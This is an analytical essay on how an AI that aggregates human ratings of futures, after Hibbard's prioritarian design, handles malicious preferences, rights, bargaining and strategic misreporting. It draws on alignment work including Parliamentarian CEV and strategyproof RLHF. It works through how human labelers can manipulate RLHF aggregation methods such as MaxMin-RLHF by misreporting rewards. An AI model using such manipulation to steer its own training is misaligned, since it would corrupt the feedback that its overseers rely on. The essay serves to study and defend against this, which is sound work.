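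Counting happiness does not help against someone who enjoys the harm. Sen's sadist takes real pleasure in torture, and Williams's prejudiced majority feels real discomfort at the minority's presence. Ng also accepts that in practice it is probably best to respect preferences unless their owners admit they are irrational, which haters seldom do. To count only happiness, Hibbard would have to separate it from the rest of people's ratings, and would lose their kinder wishes for others along with the cruel ones.

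### Pleasing haters some other way

Haters have other interests, and an AI could often serve those instead. Suppose there are ten miserable haters per victim. With a square-root curve, raising them from 0.10 to 0.15 by harming the victim adds about 0.45 to the sum. The AI could add more by raising them to 0.14 through better housing or medical care, without making anyone worse off. It would choose the second option even though the haters would prefer the first.

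Improving the haters' living conditions would also weaken the case for harming the victim later. If the haters were at 0.50 instead of 0.10, and the harm would raise them to 0.55, the threshold with a square-root curve would be 7.5 instead of 3.7, which is above the plain sum's threshold of 6. So when an AI has plenty of resources and the haters want things that resources can provide, the weighting leads it to help them first and makes it less likely to indulge their hatred afterwards.

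The reply fails if the AI can both help the haters and harm the victim. The AI would then compare better housing alone with better housing plus persecution, and it would choose the second if there were enough haters. The reply also fails for people whose hatred outweighs everything else. If a man's rating stays at 0.10 however comfortable his life is, and rises only when his enemies suffer, the AI has no other way to raise it.

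Hare hoped that haters would change if institutions discouraged their harmful desires. Kaplow and Shavell similarly suggest that policies that frustrate such desires might increase welfare in the long run by changing them. But Hibbard's AI uses the ratings of people as they are now, so a hater's change of heart doesn't count until it happens and the AI relearns his values. In his 2019 comparison with Russell's book, Hibbard also agreed wholeheartedly with Russell's warning against using AI to engineer human preferences. He called it an interesting question how people would rate futures in which their own values had changed. A committed hater would probably give a low rating to a future in which he had become tolerant.

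Chang objects that even if hatred can change, that is the wrong reason to resist it. Most people would still oppose a genocide if they were sure the majority's hatred would last forever.

### Everyone else's opinion

The calculations above assumed that only the haters and the victim care what happens. But in Hibbard's design, everyone rates the whole future, and most people dislike cruelty. Suppose each bystander's rating would fall from 0.70 to 0.69 if the AI carried out the harm. Under the plain sum, five bystanders cancel out one hater's gain of 0.05. Under a square-root curve, slightly fewer than five cancel out a contented hater's gain. A society in which decent people greatly outnumber haters is therefore fairly safe under either rule.

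The weighting is less safe if the haters are miserable, because it magnifies their gains and shrinks the objections of comfortable bystanders. It then takes 12 bystanders with the square root, or 28 with the logarithm, to offset one hater who would rise from 0.10 to 0.15. If few people outside their own group care about the victims, bystanders give them little protection even under the plain sum, and the weighting reduces that protection further.

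## Filters, rights and bargaining as other safeguards

Concave weighting helps a miserable person who hates others as readily as it helps a hungry one. To treat the two differently, an AI needs to know what people want, or what it would be doing to someone. It could discard certain wishes before adding up the rest, refuse certain acts however many people want them, or look for an outcome that people would agree to in a negotiation where the victim would at least have a say.

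In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (2010) uses "input filter" for a rule that excludes certain desires from consideration and "output filter" for a rule that excludes certain options. Most legal rights are output filters. For example, a constitutional ban on torture prohibits the act without stopping anyone from wanting it.

### Discarding malicious wishes

Harsanyi wanted to add up everyone's utilities, but according to the London Review of Books' *Human Welfare*, he purged people's preferences of "sadism, envy, resentment or malice". In a passage that Goodin quotes, he argues that a utilitarian satisfies other people's preferences out of sympathy, and that sympathy can hardly require anyone to help sadists cause needless suffering, even if a great many sadists would enjoy it.

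This argument works only on people who care about others. Harsanyi concedes in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* that reason can show people what to do only if they already want to serve common human interests. Sadists may therefore reject the filter, but a designer doesn't need their consent to use it.

If the AI filters out what haters would gain from a severe harm to one victim, even a billion of them would not be enough to justify it. No curve on Hibbard's scale can give this protection. Under the square-root curve in the previous section, 18 contented haters were enough to justify such a harm.

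Russell, in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides, proposes the same thing for AI in one line: "Zero out negative-altruism preferences (sadism, pride/envy)". The formula that Ng used for his own preferences shows how this could work, if each person can care to a different degree about each other person:

$$u_k = w_k + \sum_{i \neq k} a_{ki}\,w_i$$

As before, a negative $a$ stands for hatred. The filter replaces every negative $a_{ki}$ with 0 and leaves the positive ones alone. If a man's $a_{ki}$ for his neighbour is −0.2, a fall of 0.45 in the neighbour's welfare $w$ raises the man's rating by 0.09 before filtering and by nothing afterwards.

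It is hard to filter out hatred without also filtering out pride and envy. Suppose a man doesn't want to hurt his neighbour, but dislikes being behind him and enjoys being ahead. If he adds a quarter of the gap between his own welfare, $w_k$, and his neighbour's, $w_i$, to his own welfare, his rating is $1.25\,w_k - 0.25\,w_i$. This ranks futures exactly as $w_k - 0.2\,w_i$ does, so an AI that saw only his rankings could not distinguish him from the hater. A filter that excludes the preferences of quiet haters will therefore exclude those of competitive people too. That may be acceptable, since people can gain rank only at each other's expense.

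Harsanyi's filter also excludes resentment, which is more worrying. Enslaved people have more to resent than anyone. Their suffering would still count, but the filter would discard their wish to see their masters brought down.

Hibbard's "semantic surgery" of 2012 was a filter of this kind, aimed at hatred between groups. He specified that it would change the values the AI works from without changing the people who hold them. He didn't explain how to do this, but his later design suggests a way. The AI could show a modelled person two simulated futures that differ only in how a neighbour fares, and check whether the person gives a higher rating to the one in which the neighbour suffers.

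Even so, there may be no fact about which preferences a person has left once the malice is removed, a problem Vallentyne raises for anyone who wants to clean up a person's utilities. For example, a nationalist's pride in his country's victories may consist partly of pleasure in its enemies' defeats, and there could be several equally defensible ways to remove that pleasure from his preferences.

Better information would remove some hatred without anyone having to list forbidden motives. Harsanyi counts the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts. Coherent extrapolated volition goes further and uses what people would want if they also knew themselves better and had considered more arguments. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of someone who thinks he wants to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of his heart. He might change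 his mind if a printout of his emotions showed him that he was bitter towards people who wear them. But some people would still hate others even if they knew all the facts, so Harsanyi still needed to exclude malicious preferences.

Developers can already apply a crude filter to today's models. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests removing human feedback that could select for spite. This might make an AI easier to exploit, but the Center does not think the risk outweighs the benefit.

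### Punishment, kindness and principle

A widow who wants her husband's murderer in prison has a preference of the same form as malice, because she prefers futures in which he is worse off. An AI that filtered out her preference would still imprison murderers, since prison prevents murders and the AI counts potential victims' utilities. The filter would change the AI's decision only where punishment did no other good, as with an elderly war criminal living harmlessly under a false name. Some people would leave him in peace, which others would find monstrous.

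An exception for deserved punishment would satisfy the second group, but many people who hate others think their victims deserve punishment. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a post on LessWrong, mentions the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell. Unless the AI had its own standard for what people deserve, the exception would allow such wishes to count again.

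BLTC Research's *Preference* describes Dworkin's distinction between personal preferences, which concern what a person does or gets, and external preferences, which concern what others do or get. Dworkin would ignore all external preferences, kind or malicious, so his test doesn't require judging motives. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi also excludes every external preference from the social utility function.

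The argument for excluding kindness is that including it leads to double counting, a point Ng makes about his own concern for others. Suppose the AI has one dose of a drug that would raise Anna's utility by 0.3 or Ben's by 0.4. Ben has no friends. Anna has three, and each friend's rating rises by a fifth as much as hers. Treating Anna then adds 0.48 to the plain sum, so she gets the drug even though Ben would gain more from it. An unpopular minority would lose in the same way, even if no one wished it harm.

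In Hibbard's design, however, excluding kind wishes would be dangerous. Only living people rate futures, so animals and future generations matter to the AI only because living people care about them. Arbital argues that in a world with superintelligence, a small group of people who strongly oppose hurting animals should be able to prevent it, since few others would gain much from hurting them. Under Dworkin's test, their opposition would not be counted. The AI would also have no reason to prefer a flourishing world to an empty one after the last of its raters had died. A better rule might be to count kind wishes only when they concern beings who have no rating of their own, which would remove the double counting and still protect those beings.

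Malice can also be hard to detect, because people seldom describe their hatred as hatred. They talk about public order or God's law, and often believe what they say. Goodin points out that public discussion can improve people's wishes, because they drop demands they couldn't defend in front of others. Anthropologists found that people in Thai village meetings often voted differently from how they had said they would, as the good of the community came to matter more during the discussion. Hibbard's modelled people give their ratings alone, so they never have to defend them. But having to defend demands in public also teaches people to present hateful ones as principles, and a filter that relied on stated reasons would then miss them.

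Dworkin's test excludes moral opinions about how other people should live, whatever the motive, so it also excludes the opinions of someone campaigning against slavery. It misses personal preferences based on external ones, which Chang discusses separately. For example, a man who wants no black neighbours has a preference about his own street, but he has it because of what he thinks of black people.

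Hibbard's AI could do better than a court here, because it could test reasons instead of asking for them. If a modelled voter said he opposed immigration because it lowered wages, the AI could show him a future with just as many immigrants and higher wages. If he rated that future no better, wages were not his reason.

Somebody still has to decide which reasons to discard, and the wrong people can use a filter to exclude a minority's preferences. Harsanyi would also discount "spurious" preferences, including those that result from mental illness. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so experts designing an AI in 1970 might have discarded gay people's wishes and believed they were right to do so.

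Vallentyne thinks ignoring suspect wishes altogether goes too far. In a second version of his music example, Robert still enjoys making Maria listen to music she dislikes, but she now has a meddlesome wish that he listen to opera. Disco gives each of them 60 units of welfare, while opera gives him 120 and her 70. Both are better off with opera, but an AI that discarded the suspect part of their welfare would choose disco, because the remaining welfare totals 120 for disco and 60 for opera.

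Vallentyne would therefore use the filtered utilities only to set a benchmark. The AI would find the best option by filtered utilities, rule out every option that gave anyone less full utility than that benchmark, and choose among the rest by full utilities. It would play opera in this case, but not in the original one, where opera took Maria from 60 to 0. The rule works well for two people. Among billions, almost any departure from the benchmark would make someone worse off, so the AI would nearly always have to stay there, and the rule would amount to ignoring suspect wishes after all.

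### Rights as limits on what the AI may do

A right protects its holder whatever other people's motives are. If $C$ is the set of futures that the AI can bring about without violating anyone's rights, the AI solves

$$\max_{h \in C}\; \sum_{d} f(u_d(h))$$

The AI applies the limit before adding up preferences, so no number of people can override it. Rawls similarly put liberty before economic gains. The limit also deals with Sen's example, in which torture and taxation produce the same utilities. The AI can tell them apart because it considers what it would be doing to the rich man as well as how he would rate the result.

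Dworkin defends rights as a way to prohibit in advance decisions that are likely to result from external preferences. A legislature can't inspect its voters' motives, but it can ban school segregation. The same ban would stop an AI from segregating schools even if it had mistaken a demand based on hatred for a sincere principle. A prosperous minority can have rights too, such as the right to a fair hearing before its shops are seized, and these need not exempt it from taxes.

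Goodin objects that rights leave the haters' wishes in the calculation. Suppose an AI may not persecute a minority but has to build a noisy road. One route would lower 100 members of the minority from 0.50 to 0.45, and the other would do the same to 80 other people. Neither route violates anyone's rights, and the second hurts fewer people. But if 200 prejudiced people elsewhere would rise from 0.80 to 0.81 because the minority got the noise, an AI that maximised the plain sum would choose the first route, and so would one that used a square-root or logarithmic curve. With a filter on malice, either AI would choose the second route.

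The limits of a person's protected sphere are also hard to define. Goodin points out that every action affects someone else, so the traditional answer, that people may do as they like in matters that affect only themselves, doesn't settle the question. Designers would have to list the protected interests one by one. They would also have to decide how much risk to allow, which means weighing lives against benefits. Nearly everything a powerful AI does carries some risk to somebody, and an AI that could never take any risk of killing an innocent person could not build the road.

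Like Rawls's basic liberties, any right blocks some benefits. Suppose people have an absolute right to refuse medical treatment, and 10,000 people will die in an epidemic unless the AI vaccinates several hundred who object. The AI must then let the 10,000 die. A designer could make an exception for emergencies, but a large enough benefit would again justify overriding the individual. The exception is safer if it counts only lives saved, because a mob's enjoyment could then never trigger it.

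The LessWrong post argues against starting with such limits. A clever AI that wants to hurt someone will find ways around its constraints, so what the AI wants for her matters most to her. The post proposes giving each person meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts, as a necessary but not sufficient condition for safety.

This proposal conflicts with doing what a group wants. In the post's example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else would prefer him not to like it, and the AI could change him without side effects. They all feel equally strongly and disagree about nothing else. An AI that does what the group wants must therefore change Dave, even though giving him a real say over preferences about him would require leaving him alone.

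Hibbard's AI would alter Dave. Even if each of eight billion people gained only a millionth of a point, their gains would total 8,000 points, and Dave can lose at most 1. A concave curve would not change this. Russell's filter would not change it either, because nobody wishes Dave harm.

One way to give people such influence would be to let each person veto other people's wishes about her. The AI would then count her friends' wish that she recover from an illness, because she would accept it, and ignore her enemies' wish that she suffer. No official would have to decide what counts as malice. But a thief would veto his victims' wish for his arrest. The veto also would not protect a person from people who harm her without thinking of her, such as customers who want cheap electricity from a plant that poisons her well. It would work best as an addition to ordinary rights.

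### Bargaining, and what happens if talks fail

Nobody would agree to be persecuted, so a rule based on agreement might seem to protect people without a list of forbidden wishes or acts. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over what each would get if the talks failed. That fallback is the disagreement point. If $d_i$ is person $i$'s utility there, and everyone gains from the agreement, then

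$$\max \prod_i (u_i - d_i) \quad\text{is the same problem as}\quad \max \sum_i \log(u_i - d_i)$$

This is logarithmic weighting with a separate zero for each person. One advantage over Hibbard's formula is that the AI doesn't have to assume that one person's utility of 0.7 equals another's, because multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten, including the fallback, only adds a constant to the sum of logarithms.

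However, Nash's rule gives priority to people who have gained little from the deal, and they may not be the people who are badly off. Suppose a tenant has 0.1 and a landlord 0.6 without an agreement, and an agreement could divide a total of 1.1 between them in any way. With a logarithmic curve measured from 0, an AI would give each of them 0.55. Under Nash's rule, each gains 0.2, so the tenant gets 0.3 and the landlord 0.8. If the landlord can evict the tenant when talks fail, the tenant's fallback drops to 0 and the split becomes 0.25 and 0.85, so the landlord gains from the threat of eviction without having to carry it out.

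Majority rule needs no fallback, but it offers minorities no protection. The LessWrong post considers AIs that follow the Condorcet criterion, which requires choosing any option that would beat every other in a one-on-one vote. If 51 per cent of people agreed about everything and mildly wanted the AI to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible, the AI would do it. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared would drop the idea because persecution might start a civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI would remove that risk. Hibbard's average protects the minority much better here, even without a curve, because the majority's tiny gains add up to far less than the minority's losses.

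Another way to restrain a majority is to make it uncertain of winning. In Parliamentarian CEV, a version of coherent extrapolated volition, a modelled delegate represents each living person and negotiates over what the AI should do. The delegates bargain as if a fallback lottery, known as a random dictator, would settle the vote, so a group with 1 per cent of the votes would have a 1 per cent chance of getting exactly what it wanted. The 51 per cent would give up the persecution at once rather than risk what the other 49 per cent might do if they won.

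The lottery also gives haters a chance to win, and everyone else will pay them to give it up. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with pointing this out and illustrates it with numbers. Suppose 1 per cent of people genuinely want to create a hell for everyone but themselves. If a good future is worth 1 to an ordinary person, nothing is worth 0 and hell is worth $-L$, the lottery is worth at most

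$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times L$$

With $L$ at 10, this is 0.89, so the haters could not push ordinary people below that. It falls to 0.49 with $L$ at 50 and to −0.01 with $L$ at 100. The last figure is worse than getting nothing, so ordinary people would let the haters use all the world's resources as they liked in return for being left alone. A group therefore gets more if it wants to do more harm. Hibbard's limit of 0 to 1 on everyone's utilities would not help, because rescaling doesn't change how people rank a lottery against a sure outcome. If hell is 0 and a good future is 1, then with $L$ at 100, getting nothing becomes 0.9901 and the lottery 0.9900.

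Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

The LessWrong post attributes the mistake to using the parliament in a new setting. Nick Bostrom devised it for one person torn between several moral theories, and such theories rarely call for harming each other. A population of billions, however, is certain to include some people who want to harm others.

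Removing the lottery would not fix the problem, because the 51 per cent would be back in control. Delegates could instead be allowed to vote only for actions that make nobody worse off, but according to the post, no such actions exist among billions of people, since even doing nothing makes things worse for someone. If two people want exactly opposite things, every change that either of them cares about is ruled out. A fallback in which the AI lets nobody harm anyone else would remove the haters' leverage, but the designers would then have to decide what rights people have before the bargaining began.

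Hibbard's formula has no fallback, so a hater gets no concession for harm he might otherwise have done.

The way an AI puts people's utilities on a common scale can also hand power to one person. One method, variance normalisation, rescales everyone's utilities to vary equally across the options before adding them up. In the post's example, a man called Bob gives the highest possible utility to one option and the lowest to all the others. With $M$ options, his utilities vary so little that rescaling puts his favourite about $\sqrt{M}$ units above every other option. An ordinary person rates many options near the top and many near the bottom, so rescaling might put only about 4 units between their best and worst. Once there were about $10^{21}$ options, Bob would outvote eight billion people even if they all thought his favourite was the worst possible outcome, and there are far more possible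 futures than that.

Under Hibbard's scale, Bob could add at most 1 to the sum. But if the curve fell to minus infinity, as the logarithm and $-1/u$ do, every future except Bob's favourite would score minus infinity. He would then get his favourite even if everyone else rated it 0.01, as he would under leximin. Hibbard's requirement that $f$ stay between 0 and 1 rules out such curves and so protects everyone else from people like Bob.

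### Which safeguards fit with the curve, and in what order

Nash bargaining is more an alternative to $f$ than an addition to it. Its logarithm already favours people who have gained little, and adding $f$ would mix that with priority for the badly off in a way that would be hard to justify. Filters and rights can be combined with $f$ if the designer puts them in the right order.

The AI has to filter out malicious preferences before it uses the prioritarian curve to set each person's weight. The wealthy man rates the present at 0.10 only because a minority lives freely in his country, and would otherwise rate it at 0.80. If the AI set his weight from his original rating and then discarded his hatred, all his other wishes would still count 2.8 times as much as they should under a square-root curve, so his bigotry would give him more say over taxes and parks. If the AI filters his rating first,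 he loses the extra weight. A hater who is at 0.10 because he is hungry keeps his extra weight, but it applies only to his wishes for things like food.

The curve also makes the filter harder to build. Under the plain sum, the AI has to estimate only how much of each gain comes from malice, but under a concave curve it also has to estimate how well off the person would be without the hatred, because that level determines their weight. If the AI estimated the wealthy man's level at 0.40 instead of 0.80, his wishes would still count about 1.4 times as much as they should. Vallentyne's doubt about whether malice can be separated from the rest of a person's preferences is therefore more serious for Hibbard than for a utilitarian.

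Rights have to stay outside the sum. If the AI treated a violation as a fixed deduction from the total, a big enough crowd could outweigh it. With $\tilde u_d$ for person $d$'s filtered rating, $P(z \mid a)$ for the chance that action $a$ leads to future $z$, and $C$ now for the set of actions that violate no rights, the combined rule is

$$\max_{a \in C}\; \sum_z P(z \mid a)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} f(\tilde u_d(z))$$

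Rights and filters can make up for some of each other's failures. If the filter misclassifies a hateful demand as a matter of principle, the victim's rights still limit what the AI may do. If the list of rights has a gap, an AI that ignores malicious preferences has less reason to exploit it. Prioritarian weighting then settles ordinary conflicts, such as who has to live with road noise.

Hibbard wanted to avoid rules that a few people must write and interpret, and this design needs two sets of them, one for rights and one for filters. The filters are riskier, because outsiders can compare a published list of rights with what the AI does but would find it much harder to check whether the AI has judged somebody's motives correctly. Where a right and a filter would prevent the same harm, the right is the safer choice.

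## The incentive to overstate dissatisfaction

Rights and filters restrict what an AI does with people's ratings, but prioritarian weighting works as intended only if the ratings are honest. Suppose Alice rates one future at 0.7 and another at 0.5, and the AI has to choose between them. Under the plain sum, her influence on the choice is the gap between her ratings, 0.2. If she understates both by 0.5, reporting 0.2 and 0, the gap is still 0.2 and she gains nothing. With a square-root curve, the same lie more than triples her influence:

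$$\sqrt{0.7}-\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.13 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \sqrt{0.2}-\sqrt{0}\approx 0.45$$

She has this incentive under every strictly concave curve, because a gap of a given size counts for more the lower it lies on the scale. She gains more from the lie when the curve is steeper. Under the exponential curve with $\lambda$ at 4.62, the lie raises her influence tenfold, from 0.06 to 0.61. A designer can't reduce this gain without also reducing the priority for someone whose true ratings are 0.2 and 0, since the AI receives the same two numbers from both people.

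Hibbard argued that subjective ratings can do only limited damage, because a person who rates every future equally low has no effect on the AI's choices. That is true under any curve, but Alice doesn't have to rate the futures equally. She could report 0.05 for the one she prefers and 0 for the other, claiming to be almost completely miserable either way. This would cut her influence from 0.2 to 0.05 under the plain sum, but raise it from 0.13 to 0.22 under a square-root curve.

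The curve also affects which lies gain the most influence. Suppose people can shift only one rating, by 0.1, without being caught. Under the plain sum, raising the rating of the future they prefer works as well as lowering the rating of the other. With a square-root curve, someone whose true ratings are 0.2 and 0.1 gains 0.10 in influence by raising the 0.2 to 0.3, but 0.32 by lowering the 0.1 to 0. People would therefore learn to exaggerate how much they would suffer if they didn't get their way.

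### When everybody exaggerates

Alice can do better still by reporting 1 for the future she prefers and 0 for the other. Her influence is then 1 under the plain sum and under any curve that runs from 0 to 1, and nobody can have more. With only two futures to choose from, this report can never hurt her, whatever other people report. Everyone else has the same reason to make it. If $n_A$ people prefer future A and $n_B$ prefer future B, the totals become

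$$n_A f(1) + n_B f(0) = n_A \qquad\text{and}\qquad n_B f(1) + n_A f(0) = n_B$$

Once every rating is 0 or 1, the weighted sum becomes a majority vote, and the AI chooses whichever future more people prefer. Leximin gives the same result because it ranks the future with fewer zeros higher. Maximin produces a tie if each future has at least one supporter, since the lowest rating is then 0 in both.

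In an earlier example, a change would raise 90 people from 0.6 to 0.7 and lower 10 people from 0.6 to 0.1. The exponential curve protects the 10 if everyone reports honestly, but if everyone exaggerates, the change wins by 90 to 10. Exaggeration can also leave the minority less protected than a plain sum of honest reports would. Suppose 60 people would gain 0.1 each and 40 would lose 0.5 each. The honest sum rejects the change because the losses total 20 and the gains only 6, but if everyone exaggerates, the change wins by 60 to 40.

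With more than two futures, the best report depends on what other people are likely to do. Someone might do better by giving a tolerable compromise a high rating, for example. But the curve makes no difference to a population that understands it, because anyone who wants to add an amount $t$ to a future's total can report $f^{-1}(t)$. Under a square-root curve, someone who wants to add 0.5 reports 0.25. Strategic people can therefore achieve the same results under any continuous curve from 0 to 1 as under the plain sum, by submitting different numbers. The curve affects only the influence of people who don't adjust their reports.

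If only some people lie, the weighting still provides part of its protection. An exaggerator who reports ratings of 1 and 0 has an influence of 1. Under the plain sum, it takes six honest people with ratings of 0.2 and 0 to outweigh her, but with a square-root curve it takes three. However, the curve reduces the influence of honest people with higher ratings. If their ratings are 0.7 and 0.5, the number needed rises from six to eight.

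### Gaming averages and maximin

Researchers have found similar incentives in methods proposed for real systems. In the Moral Machine experiment, millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. A later proposal described each participant by a list of weights on the features of an accident, and averaged the lists to get a policy for the car. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examined what this averaging does to a minority.

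The model has two groups whose members agree completely among themselves. It represents each list of weights as an arrow of length 1, so only the arrow's direction matters and nobody can gain influence by claiming to care more. If the minority makes up 30 per cent of the population and its arrow is at right angles to the majority's, the average of everyone's arrows points 23 degrees from the majority's arrow towards the minority's, and the minority wins about 26 per cent of the disputed cases. If the two groups' arrows are 150 degrees apart, it wins only about 13 per cent. So even with honest reports, the minority wins less than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

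Strategic reports make this worse. The minority can pull the average towards itself by reporting a more extreme direction, but the majority can always report a direction that cancels the pull. In the example, the minority reports an arrow at right angles to what the majority wants, the majority tilts its own arrow about 25 degrees the other way, and the average lands exactly where the majority wanted it. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the groups settle on reports that neither would gain by changing. If the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed, they never settle. The researchers also argue, less formally, that the members of a group don't need to coordinate, as long as they know the groups' sizes and where the average points.

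This is a simplified model of a different rule from Hibbard's, but it undermines his appeal to "one person, one vote", because the people in the model also have equal influence and the majority still takes everything.

A rule designed for the worst off is also easy to game. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, demonstrate this for *MaxMin-RLHF*, which maximises the reward of whichever group is doing worst. Their example has two labelers, here called Carl and Dana, and two options, each with a certain amount of two features. Option $a$ has 1/2 of each feature, while option $b$ has 3/4 of the first and none of the second. Carl cares only about the first feature, so his weights are (1, 0). Dana's are (1/2, 1/2). Multiplying weights by amounts gives their rewards:

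| | Option $a$ | Option $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Carl, honest | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Dana, honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Carl, lying | 0 | 3/4 |

With honest reports, the lowest reward is 1/2 under $a$ and 3/8 under $b$, so the system chooses $a$. Carl then claims weights of (1, −1), as if he hated the second feature. His reported reward for $a$ falls to 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, which makes him appear to be the worst-off person under $a$. The lowest reported reward under $b$ is still 3/8, so the system switches to $b$. Carl's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and Dana's falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

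The example assumes the system must pick a single option. If it could randomize between options, it would respond to Carl's lie by picking $b$ four times in seven. His average reward would then be 0.64, so he would still gain from lying, though less.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a variant to show that people can manipulate the plain sum too. Dana now cares only about the second feature, so $a$ gives her 1/2 and $b$ gives her nothing. A square-root curve also fails on these numbers. With honest reports, $a$ scores 1.41 and $b$ scores 0.87. After Carl's lie, $a$ scores only 0.71, so the AI chooses $b$ and Dana gets nothing. The lie makes Carl appear to be the one facing ruin, so the AI ruins Dana for his modest gain, which is the outcome the curve was meant to prevent.

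A single liar can also outweigh a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose 99 people each prefer one option by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a total of 0.99. One person who slightly prefers the other option can get that option by reporting a gap of 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one labeler can reduce total welfare almost to zero under Zhong and colleagues' method for maximising the sum of several people's rewards.

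### What honesty costs

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. A rule that gives priority to the worst off cannot be strategyproof if it relies on asking people how badly off they are.

To see why, compare Alice with Beth, whose true rating of every future is 0.5 lower than Alice's. The two women want exactly the same things. They rank the futures in the same order, and if they maximise their expected ratings, they would also make the same choices between gambles. Now suppose the rule gave Beth's report more influence because she is worse off. Alice would get a better result by submitting Beth's report than by submitting her own, so the rule would not be strategyproof. With $u$ for Alice's ratings, $x(r)$ for the possibly random future that the rule chooses when she reports $r$, and $c$ for the difference between the women, strategyproofness requires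 both

$$\mathbb{E}[u(x(u))] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(x(u-c))] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[u(x(u-c))] - c \ge \mathbb{E}[u(x(u))] - c$$

The first inequality means that Alice gains nothing by lying, and the second means the same for Beth. Together, they imply that the two reports lead to equally good results for both women. The argument assumes that people care only about which future the AI chooses. Someone who dislikes lying or fears exposure might still tell the truth. But a designer who wants to favour people at the bottom of the scale has to rely on such motives, or on evidence other than people's own reports.

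Strategyproofness can also conflict with a designer's wish not to favour anyone. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that leave nothing to chance, can select any of at least three options and accept every possible ranking from the voters. Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which means it always picks one particular voter's favourite.

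Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the result to RLHF by turning elections into training problems. Each labeler has a reward of 1 for their favourite option, slightly less than 1 for their second choice and almost 0 for everything else. If a training method were strategyproof on these problems, a voting rule that copied its choices would be strategyproof too. By the theorem, such a method must either follow one labeler's preferences or choose only from a fixed pair of options.

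Obeying a single labeler, or dictator, can lose almost all the available reward. Suppose there are 100 labelers, and the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, while his second choice is everyone else's favourite. His favourite gives a total reward of about 1, while his second choice gives about 100. Restricting the choice to two fixed options is no better if everyone dislikes both. Choosing at random doesn't avoid the loss either, because Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules restricted to two options. If all 100 labelers have different favourites but share a second choice, picking a random labeler's favourite gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice gives nearly 100.

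In the worst case, then, a strategyproof method with $k$ labelers achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total. A prioritarian would judge the result just as harshly, since 99 of the 100 people end up near 0. But this worst-case limit applies to methods that must work for any preferences people might have. Stronger assumptions about those preferences can allow better results.

### Hospitals and welfare offices

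These proofs show what people could gain by lying, but not how many would try. Institutions that serve the worst off first have some experience with people exaggerating their need.

Livers for transplant are scarce, and American hospitals give priority to the sickest patients. Until early 2002, a patient in intensive care ranked higher on the waiting list, and the hospital decided who was in intensive care. The waiting list then switched to a score based on three blood tests. In *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (2010), the economist Jason Snyder found that hospitals put fewer liver patients in intensive care after the change, and that the decline was steepest where several transplant centres competed for the same organs. If patients had become healthier, the decline should not have depended on how many rivals a hospital had.

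Blood tests are harder to fake than a need for intensive care, but it can be done. In 2012, German investigators discovered that doctors at several hospitals had falsified records to move their liver patients up the list, for instance by reporting dialysis that never took place.

Heart transplants show what can happen when priority depends on treatment. In October 2018, the United States replaced its three main levels of urgency for adult heart patients with six, and gave high priority to patients on certain temporary heart pumps. Rebecca Cogswell and colleagues reported in 2020 that the share of recipients who were on temporary support before transplant rose from about 10 to about 41 per cent. Part of the rise was intended, because the new rules sent more hearts to patients who were already on pumps. But doctors also choose who gets a pump, and the pumps can cause bleeding, strokes and infections.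 A doctor who uses one to win priority for a patient puts that patient in more danger, rather than just reporting more danger.

Hibbard compared his function to means testing, which has similar problems. Colombia scored households from 0 to 100 on a poverty index and offered subsidised health insurance to those below a cut-off of 47. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that a suspicious number of households began scoring just below the cut-off around the time local officials learned the formula. The effect was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were altering scores to win votes.

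Mexico's Oportunidades programme asked people applying for cash payments what they owned, then sent someone to check. *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program* (César Martinelli and Susan Parker, 2009) compares their answers with what the visits found. Many applicants had concealed possessions that might have disqualified them. Others had claimed basic amenities their homes lacked, such as a toilet, apparently out of embarrassment. So some of the poorest applicants understated their need, while better-off ones exaggerated it.

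These cases involve large personal benefits, such as an organ or a regular income. But a single person's rating would hardly ever change a decision that affects billions of people, so most people would have little reason to bother to lie. The danger comes more from organisations that can coordinate many reports, as the hospitals and Colombian officials did.

### When the AI models people instead of asking them

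Hibbard's AI learns about people by observing them over a long time, which he compares to how old friends and married couples learn each other's tastes and finish each other's sentences. Because it relies on this observation, nobody could fool it by filling in a form dishonestly.

But the AI gets its ratings by questioning the modelled person, and an accurate model of someone who would lie to get her way will lie too. The designers could try to keep the modelled person from realising that anything depends on her answers. They could also try to have the AI read her values directly from the model, but Hibbard says we don't know how to do that.

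Even if the designers solve this problem and every rating is sincere, the AI will reward dissatisfaction regardless of how people came to feel it. Suppose two villages suffered the same injustice a generation ago and now live equally well. People in the first have made peace with it and rate the present at 0.5, while people in the second have kept the grievance alive and rate it at 0.2. If a grant would raise either village's ratings by 0.1, then under a square-root curve the gain counts as 0.07 per person in the first village and 0.10 in the second, so the AI gives the grant to the second.

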